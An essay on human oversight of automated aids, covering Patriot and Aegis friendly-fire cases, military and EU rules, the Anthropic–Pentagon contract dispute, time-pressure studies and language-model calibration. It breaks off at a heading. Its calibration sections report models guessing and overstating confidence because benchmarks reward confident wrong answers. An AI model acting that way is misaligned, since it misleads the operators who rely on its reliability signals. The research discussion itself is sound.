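Someone also has to choose the few cues that fit on the screen. After *Vincennes*, altitude was an obvious choice because the crew's mistake was known. An altitude arrow would not have helped the crew of *Gettysburg*, who needed to know that their IFF replies were old or missing. The TADMUS display showed current data in blue-green and older data in gray, which might have helped, but only if the system could tell that a reply was old.

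## The case for limits set by people, not by the machine

Confidence figures, refusals and evidence panels all depend on the system detecting that something is wrong, and people who favor fixed limits doubt that it will. A system that is wrong about a situation will often be wrong about its own reliability there too, because it computes both from the same data. Patriot's computer labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because the jet met its criteria for one. A confidence figure based on how well the jet matched those criteria might have been high.

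On this view, people should find a system's limits by testing it, restrict its use to conditions where it did well, and teach crews those limits beforehand. Testers know the right answers, so they can find errors that the system cannot detect. The crew also has nothing extra to read during the event.

Suppose an aid is right about 95% of the time on familiar contacts and 50% on unfamiliar ones, but cannot tell the two apart and displays 95% confidence for all of them. (These numbers are invented.) If 2% of contacts in testing are unfamiliar, the aid is right about 94% of the time and looks well calibrated. If 30% are unfamiliar in a war, it is right about 82% of the time but still displays 95%. Testers who know what makes a contact unfamiliar, such as a friendly jet descending toward its base, can tell commanders when not to use the aid.

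Some systems, such as COMPOSER, can detect many unfamiliar cases themselves. The argument for fixed limits is strongest for the errors that such checks miss.

### Hawley's argument from Patriot

John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who studied the 2003 shootdowns for the Army, makes the fullest case for this view. By 2017 he had been familiar with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years and had become less optimistic about automated weapons.

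Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where one kind of contact was much easier to mistake for another. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" in those conditions, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

Operators were supposed to handle those situations, but automatic mode gave them few "decision leverage points", places where they could influence the software's decisions as it worked. They could stop an engagement, but only if they realized in time that something was wrong. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are so bad at this kind of monitoring that expecting them to do it reliably is often unreasonable. He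 also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Hawley wants to train crews to doubt the system. Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills, which he believes made the operators as brittle as the software. He wants instructors to give crews "tough cases" until they learn when they can trust the system and when they need to check it. A crew might practice on a friendly jet that appears on screen as a missile. Hawley concedes that extreme situations are hard to train for, even in a simulator.

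The Army had once set the limit Hawley wanted. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Later upgrades let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while cutting crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

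This history supports Hawley's judgment of the software, but it also shows that the people who set fixed limits can drop them, and that a run of successes makes this tempting.

### What the Army changed and what it didn't

Hawley described the Army's response in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, in which Patriot fires only if an operator explicitly consents to the engagement. This setting replaced the improvised practice of putting launchers on standby, which had failed badly with the F/A-18. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and let units acquire separate training equipment.

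Hawley's team considered changes to training the most important reform. With the Army's Air Defense School, the team had designed a course based on deliberate practice, with expert operators as instructors. They tried it with soldiers from an operational unit and reported good results. The Army adopted the equipment but did little to restructure the training. In 2017, Hawley found that courses were still not much longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

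There is strong evidence that Patriot crews needed better training. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the rote drills, and the Pentagon's head of operational testing later found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The evidence that Hawley's kind of training would prevent shootdowns is much weaker, since it consists mainly of one demonstration run by the people who designed the course.

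The strictest new limit came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in Iraq. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Patriot fired no more missiles in that invasion, so it hit no more friendly jets. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. This drawback didn't show because, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

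### The Army's and the Navy's approaches

Kahn and colleagues, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how much depends on an organization's rules. The two systems have similar modes, which let the crew identify contacts by hand, have the software identify them but fire manually, or let the software fire unless someone stops it.

The Army and Navy used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify each contact and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training also stresses that they are responsible.

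A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. If time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. This default protects the ship from a missile but endangers any friendly aircraft whose reply doesn't get through. In 2024, the crew of *Gettysburg* treated silent jets in much the same way.

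Neither approach prevented disaster. The *Vincennes* crew shot down an airliner although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing, and Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a Patriot operator personally confirmed a wrong identification. The known shootdowns are too few, and the threats the two systems faced too different, to show which approach is safer. But these cases do show that requiring a person's approval is a weak safeguard if that person has no independent reason to refuse.

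### What American and European rules require

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version took effect on January 25, 2023. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and training that teaches operators and commanders what the system can and cannot do. Designers must also make the weapon stay within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must break off the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing.

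The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon, as Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) points out. Senior officials must approve some new weapons, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis provide this kind of defense.

The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this phrase has no formal definition, and American diplomats have described the vagueness as deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, but an undefined standard can be weakly applied. Hawley saw this with Patriot,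 which had long operated under an undefined requirement for "positive human control" that officials considered met if somebody was sitting at the console.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so some of these requirements may already have changed.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. It does cover many emergency services, because it classes software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch as high-risk. Three of its articles bear directly on competence limits:

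- Article 13 requires instructions that state the accuracy the provider found in testing and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and robustness against errors and faults.

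For the Copenhagen software, Article 13 would presumably require telling the emergency service how accuracy falls when callers speak English or have a heavy dialect. The Act as adopted applied these duties to dispatch software from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

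Written instructions alone may change little. Kahn and colleagues report that in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts. Regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The suspension takes effect even if the driver ignores the alerts. Regulators began investigating the update the following April, and the update's effect was still unclear when Kahn and colleagues wrote.

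### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer may also set a limit that its customer rejects. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, from the court's opinion, that Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

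Only the ban on autonomous warfare was based on what the models could do reliably. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's leading models were not reliable enough to power them. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, a problem that better software would not fix.

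The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in either use, but wanted Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The June memorandum made that position policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

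Both sides have a good argument about reliability. A developer knows how its model was built and where it tends to fail, and a commander who has never seen those failures may expect too much of it. But a system is also unreliable if its vendor can withdraw it in the middle of an operation. Unannounced changes are a particular problem for fixed limits, because a limit that testers measured on one version may be wrong for the next.

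In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two legal powers. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that on August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and not based on a credible threat. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

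These rulings concern the government's powers over its suppliers, so they do not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Testing could help answer that. The parties could also have agreed that Anthropic would document where Claude fails and the department would decide what to do about it. That would satisfy a company that only wanted to inform its customer, but not one that refuses to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe.

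### Unlisted tasks and unexpected faults

Fixed limits suit a machine with one job, but a general-purpose model can summarize a patient's notes, translate a call and suggest a target, and nobody can test every task users will think of. Just Security adds that it is unclear how Directive 3000.09 classifies AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander, since its definitions concern weapon systems.

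An organization can instead list the tasks it has tested and permit only those. A hospital might let a model summarize notes but block it from recommending doses. The AI Act encourages this by giving a provider's legal duties to anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a new, high-risk use. But the hospital then loses much of the versatility it bought the model for, and the inputs vary even within a permitted task. A model tested on tidy notes may fail on notes that a doctor typed during a resuscitation.

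Faults that arise during a mission are harder to handle. The 1991 manual warned Navy crews in general terms that IFF could malfunction, but those on duty in *Gettysburg* needed to know that theirs was malfunctioning that night. People can write a rule for this in advance, such as "If IFF has not been checked in the past hour, do not treat silence as a sign of an enemy." The system then only has to track the time since the last check, which is far easier than estimating whether its identification is right. But the rule would miss an intermittent fault that appeared five minutes after a successful check.

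Designers can also get the rule wrong. The stall warning on Air France 447 stopped sounding, as it was designed to, in a situation its designers had not expected.

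## Whether hurried people can use the message

Confidence figures, refusals and evidence panels help an operator under pressure only if the operator can take in what the system displays. Researchers have mostly studied time pressure and reliability messages separately. Some have shortened the time people have to use a machine's advice, without telling them how reliable each piece of advice was. Others have tested reliability messages without changing the time limit. As a result, we know a fair amount about how a deadline changes people's reliance on machines, but much less about which messages they can still use when a deadline is close.

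### What a deadline does to reliance

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly MIT students, to assign missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or use software that produced a workable but usually imperfect plan. In one version they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to replan.

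In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology staff, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

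Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 online volunteers 20 minutes of logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. About 60% of the AI's recommendations were the best choice, and the rest were wrong or second-best. Some volunteers saw the recommendation immediately, and others only after giving their own answer. Volunteers under time pressure had a timer suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could take longer.

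| Who took part | Time pressure | Change in reliance | Change in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people planning strikes | 90 seconds to replan | Odds of calling on the software doubled | No significant change |
| 28 pathology staff | 10 seconds per image | Weight given to the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54 | Average error with AI went from 11.7 to 12.2 points, possibly by chance |
| Volunteers who saw advice first | 60 seconds suggested | Followed 59% of flawed recommendations, up from 41% | Average score went from 0.77 to 0.74 |
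| Volunteers who answered first | 60 seconds suggested | Followed 44% of flawed recommendations, up from 36% | Average score went from 0.79 to 0.76 |

A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it. The figures here come from *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment.

People in a hurry are often right to rely more on a machine. Volunteers without AI scored 0.66 with no timer and 0.51 with one, while the AI alone would have scored 0.70. Under the countdown, the pathologists' average error without AI rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points, and it rose less with AI. The AI may therefore have reduced the effect of the deadline, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The pathologists also always used the AI in the second round, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

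Designers need to account for this when choosing the confidence level below which an aid warns people. Suppose an aid is 60% confident and the volunteers' scores are their chances of being right. An unhurried volunteer would be right 66% of the time alone and should overrule the aid, while a hurried one would be right 51% of the time and should follow it. If designers choose the warning level by testing unhurried people, hurried operators who heed the warning will reject advice that is better than their own judgment.

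Some of the extra reliance still does harm. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often the AI moved a pathologist's estimate across that threshold. In 38 of 560 estimates, the pathologist changed from a right answer to a wrong one when the AI's estimate was wrong. In 29, the pathologist changed from a wrong answer to a right one when the AI's estimate was correct. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seems to have made them worse. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

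The pathologists may not have noticed that they were relying on the AI more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which seems to analyze the same estimates, reports that their average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. People who feel no less confident have little reason to look for a warning, so they probably won't read a reliability message that they must open or ask for.

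A deadline does not always increase reliance on AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants formed a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. Shortening the time for the first answer had no consistent effect.

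Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer they already have, whether it came from the machine or they had already committed to their own. This would explain most of these results, but the volunteers who answered first don't fit neatly. They also followed somewhat more flawed advice under pressure, though the increase was smaller than for those who saw the advice immediately.

None of these experiments showed people how confident the machine was. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval battle game in which 26 players had 30 seconds per decision to divide aircraft between attack and defense, with advice from two AI systems. Half the players also saw a confidence score with each recommendation, but the analysis of players' strategies combined the two groups, so it does not show whether the scores helped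 people in a hurry. The closest test is still the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which confidence labels did not make students more accurate within a 25-second limit.

### When a warning is not enough

A Canadian study, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), tested a very simple warning. People played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a computer simulation. Figures walked into and out of view one at a time, and the player had to shoot enemies and spare friends. A handheld map showed each friendly soldier as a blue dot. In a first experiment with 24 people, players with the map shot fewer friends and more enemies than players with no aid.

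In the second experiment, another 24 volunteers, none of them recruited as soldiers, played four rounds, and the researchers discarded one person's results. The map was live in the first and last rounds and ten seconds out of date in the middle two. The players learned of the delay only before the third round.

Participants hit more than 90% of enemies in every round, but they shot at friends significantly more often with the delayed map. Knowing about the delay made no measurable difference. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation because they did as well in the last round as in the first.

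The order of the rounds makes this a hard test of the warning. Everyone had already played a full round with the delayed map before hearing about the delay, so they may have formed habits that were hard to drop, or noticed the problem themselves. With so few players, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Still, it doesn't support the idea that telling people about a fault is enough to protect them from it.

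The warning also left the players with a difficult calculation. A soldier walking at a normal pace covers about 14 meters in ten seconds, so a player who saw a figure with no dot beside it had to work out whether the figure could have walked there from a nearby dot. Instead, the players became more willing to shoot, much as crews in combat have taken "unknown" to mean "enemy". If the map drew a 14-meter circle around each dot, players would need only a simple rule, such as checking the uniform of anyone inside a circle before shooting. Bryant and Smith did not test a display like this.

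Admitting a fault can also discourage people from using a system that would have helped them. Boussemart and colleagues told their participants that the planning software would give a correct but probably imperfect plan. Some therefore refused to use it, feeling that they could do better by hand. The participant with the best score under time pressure considered the software good enough, accepted its new plan and reassigned two missiles. Calling the plan imperfect was accurate, but people needed to know whether it would be better than one they could make in 90 seconds.

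### How readers take a language model's words

People may understand a language model's doubt more easily when it is expressed in ordinary sentences than as a percentage, but they can also misjudge it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of several models, including GPT-3.5, in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The questions were multiple-choice or needed a short answer, and the models explained their answers in their usual style.

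Readers overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did, so it contained useful information about reliability that the explanations left out. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then changed the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" when it was low. Readers' confidence moved closer to the models', and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that stating a model's doubts in words can help readers, though it works only if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

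The wording matters too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them consult a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

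An operator could react differently to two sentences that express the same doubt. A designer can avoid this by giving the model a few fixed phrases and teaching operators what each one means. People still followed some wrong answers that came with first-person hedges.

Neither study put readers under time pressure. A hurried reader might skip the opening words and accept a wrong answer, or might see "not sure" and reject a correct answer without reading on. The two studies don't show which mistake is more likely.

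### Colored signals in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from a busy workplace concerns a tool that shows very little text unless it finds a problem. AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in Nairobi, runs a language model in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It then shows one of three colors:

- Green means that the model has no concerns, and the clinician can carry on.
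- Yellow means that it has a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means that it has a serious concern, which the clinician must look at before continuing.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. In a sample of records that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study.

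The colors grade the model's concern about the clinician's decision, not its confidence in its own assessment. Red could appear whether the model's confidence that the dose is dangerous is high or low. Green could mean that the model correctly found no problem, or that it missed one. The results show that clinicians can use three colors during ordinary work, but not how they would respond if the colors measured the model's confidence. An operator who used both kinds of display could badly misread one of them, because red would mean "look at this now" on one and "don't rely on this" on the other.

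Each color in the design nevertheless calls for a different action, a feature worth copying. The design also interrupts people only when a case seems to need it.

The tool worked partly because Penda had colleagues encourage clinicians to use it and measured whether they did. Over time, clinicians who had the tool triggered fewer red signals in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it.

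The records showed fewer errors, but the difference in how patients recovered was not statistically significant. Penda and the health nonprofit PATH set up a randomized trial to measure the effect on patients more directly. But comparing the tool with no tool cannot show whether three colors work better than two colors or a sentence of text. A clinic visit also lasts minutes, and a clinician can usually pause to read a red warning, but a dispatcher listening to a caller or a missile crew with a contact approaching may not be able to.

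### What ambulance crews ask for

For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians on ambulance crews in the United States about the technology they use and the AI they might accept. Fifteen worried that AI would add to their mental load or distract them. Four thought it could take too much time, particularly if they had to check its output elsewhere.

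Crews need their eyes for nearly every device they already use, and their hands for most. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend spoken output, with text on a screen as a backup. That would leave the crew free to watch the patient, but a spoken warning would have to compete with the radio, and crew members described radio messages that were mumbled, fast and easy to miss.

Hou and colleagues also propose adjusting the system to the urgency of the call. During a cardiac arrest or serious injury, it would collect data without showing the crew any prompt they had to evaluate. In moderately urgent calls, it would help on request, and it would make suggestions without being asked only in the least urgent calls.

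That rule would remove most confidence figures from the calls where a mistake does the most harm, but it need not remove every message about reliability. Hou and colleagues want systems to announce faults, for example "Vital signs trend analysis unavailable due to sensor malfunction". A crew that reads this notice knows to stop waiting for the analysis and doesn't have to weigh anything. Hou and colleagues based their proposals on what crews said about imagined systems, and have not yet tested the proposals.

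### Length, timing, levels and practice

The case for short messages is strong but indirect, because none of these experiments compared a short reliability message with a long one under a deadline. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without good reason even when they had time to read them, and the Navy's test officers preferred panels they could read at a glance. A message should probably also include the action the operator should take. "Map 10 seconds old" is shorter than "Check uniforms near blue dots" but leaves the operator more to work out.

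The evidence on timing is better. In the alien puzzles, asking hurried volunteers to answer before they saw the AI's advice reduced how often they followed flawed recommendations, from 59% to 44%. At that rate, they would follow about six fewer in every 100 puzzles. Answering first took 14 more seconds per puzzle, and average scores were about the same either way. It seemed most worthwhile for volunteers who relied heavily on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

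A fourteen-second pause is a small part of a clinic visit, but a missile crew may not have time for it. Operators without that time need the warning either before the event or together with the advice. But the Canadian players heard about the delay before their round began, so an early warning is not enough by itself. They probably also needed a rule for using the delayed map and some practice with it.

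AI Consult's three colors fit the rule that an extra level is worth having only if it calls for a different action. None of these studies varied both the number of levels and the time limit, so the best number of levels for someone with ten seconds is unknown.

There is more evidence that practice helps. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which stress worsened paramedics' overall performance, communication and memory of the case, but left well-rehearsed checklist steps intact. Their own interviewees said that under pressure people "fall to the level" of their training. In the strike planning experiment, several participants realized afterward that they should have used the software when the orders changed, but said they had felt too rushed to think clearly. They had each received a short, untimed training session, and people generally did better in their second scenario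 than their first.

What people practice matters as much as how long they practice. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 volunteers alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working against the timer, they tended to work in the same hurried way without it. A crew that practices only fast decisions may therefore rush even when it has time to check, as Hawley says Patriot crews learned to do.

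People also need to find out which of their decisions was wrong. The players in the naval game saw a final score after a series of decisions. When they lost, they often changed the timing of their attacks, although the timing of their defense had affected the score more. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong decision. A crew told only "aircraft lost" at the end of a training exercise could learn to distrust an accurate display and keep trusting a faulty one. Instructors can prevent this by replaying each decision and explaining what the system showed, how reliable it was and what the contact turned out to be.

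### From volunteers to trained crews

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, whose mistakes cost them at most a small bonus. The tendency to lean on a machine's advice under time pressure seems to carry over to professionals, since the pathologists showed it too, but the size of the effect may differ. Estimating tumor cells is a routine task, but pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of cases waiting rather than from a ten-second countdown. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experts behave much like online volunteers, but say nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

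Experience can make people rely less on an AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* sorted the pathologists into four levels of experience, from less than five years to more than 15. Each higher level reduced the weight they gave the AI by about 0.06, as much as the countdown increased it. But more experienced people may also ignore good advice, and training can make people rely on software more. One strike planning participant, a very experienced Air Force officer, had learned to trust planning software and accepted its plan as good enough. He was right to do so in that task, but similar training misled the Patriot crews.

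Researchers who test messages on real crews will need to record what the crews do, because asking them whether they trust the system is a poor substitute. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that few measured whether people changed their behavior after an AI made mistakes. In one that did, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance on the AI. A crew member could sincerely report understanding a warning and still follow the advice it was about.

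Crews also work in teams, whereas the strike planners, pathologists and puzzle solvers worked alone and read the screen themselves. On *Vincennes*, the captain heard the label "F-14" from other people. A confidence level on the operator's console would have helped him only if someone had repeated it with the label, over a noisy voice circuit during a gunfight.

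## Whether language models know when they are likely to fail

Even a warning that a hurried operator can use does harm if it appears on the wrong cases. Nobody can test a general-purpose language model on every task, so warnings about its answers have to come largely from the model itself. Current models can often distinguish their stronger answers from weaker ones, but many greatly overstate how likely an answer is to be right.

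### Three places to find a model's confidence

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word. If an aid must answer "jet", "missile" or "drone", its designers can read off the probability it gave to each without delaying the answer. However, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. The method also works best for one-word answers, since a long answer can have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps usually determine the answer, so the final word may have a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was weak.

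Designers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which showed that the model was guessing. But when they asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model always answered 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1, so several matching answers could still all be wrong.

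The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that the stated confidence may reflect a learned way of talking rather than the model's internal uncertainty.

An operator with seconds to decide could nearly always see the model's stated confidence, and could also see the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer if the designers control the model. Checking whether several answers to the same question agree is possible in that time if the answers are short and several copies of the model can run at once, though this takes more computing power. None of these methods is fast if the model reasons for minutes before it answers.

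### Why models guess

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the probabilities large models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions were fairly well calibrated. Calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, which is a bad sign for emergencies, where the right answer may not be among the options people have considered.

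Those models had mostly learned to predict text. Developers then train models further to be helpful, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. This tends to weaken calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before such training and less closely afterward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests this happens because people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

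Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers compete on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but may still have scored "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

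Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. For a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. By the same rule as in the sepsis example, answering then raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. They think it impractical to match penalties to real harms in a general test, but an ambulance service testing a model for one job could choose a target based on the harm mistakes would cause in that job.

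This argument explains why a model would guess even if it had good information about its own uncertainty, but it doesn't show that models have that information. If they don't, changing the scoring would mostly teach them to decline more often, without making them better at choosing when to do so.

### Where models stood in late 2026

One benchmark does penalize guessing. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions in fields such as health, law and engineering, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a best score of 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become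 too easy.

The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model does not get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The lowest rate fell from 17% in Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results to 4% by November 1, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is a large improvement, but a model can lower its rate by declining too much. Argon's net score was not among the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

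The most accurate model on November 1 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% of its answers right. Its net score was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong, and it left about 10% of questions without a full answer. The model with the best net score, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. A doctor who can look up a drug dose in a few seconds would be better off with Gemini, because it leaves more questions unanswered and gives fewer wrong answers.

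Operators can't assume that a more capable model will decline to answer more readily. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in April, and 28% for GLM-5.2, a smaller model that scored lower on overall ability.

Stated confidence also varies by developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when that evidence was buried in other material. No model declined to answer any question, but the audit gave no credit for declining.

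ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions that had never been published. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, on which lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser.

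The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge. To separate the two, each score can be compared with the one that the same accuracy would give if every answer were stated with the same confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. Its actual score was 28% better than that. A volunteer with one minute per question and internet access was right only 70.5% of the time, which would have given a score of 0.208, but scored 0.105. The volunteer was therefore much better than the model at telling good answers from bad ones. However, this is only one person, and a quarter of the questions were about things nobody could know without having been there, which may be easy for a person to spot.

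Faster models and settings seem to be worse at predicting their own failures. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and 0.117 at its standard setting, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a model built to be fast and cheap, had the worst score, 0.367. Designers who need an answer in two seconds may have to choose such a model or setting, so they should measure calibration on the exact version that operators will use.

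### Questions that have no answer

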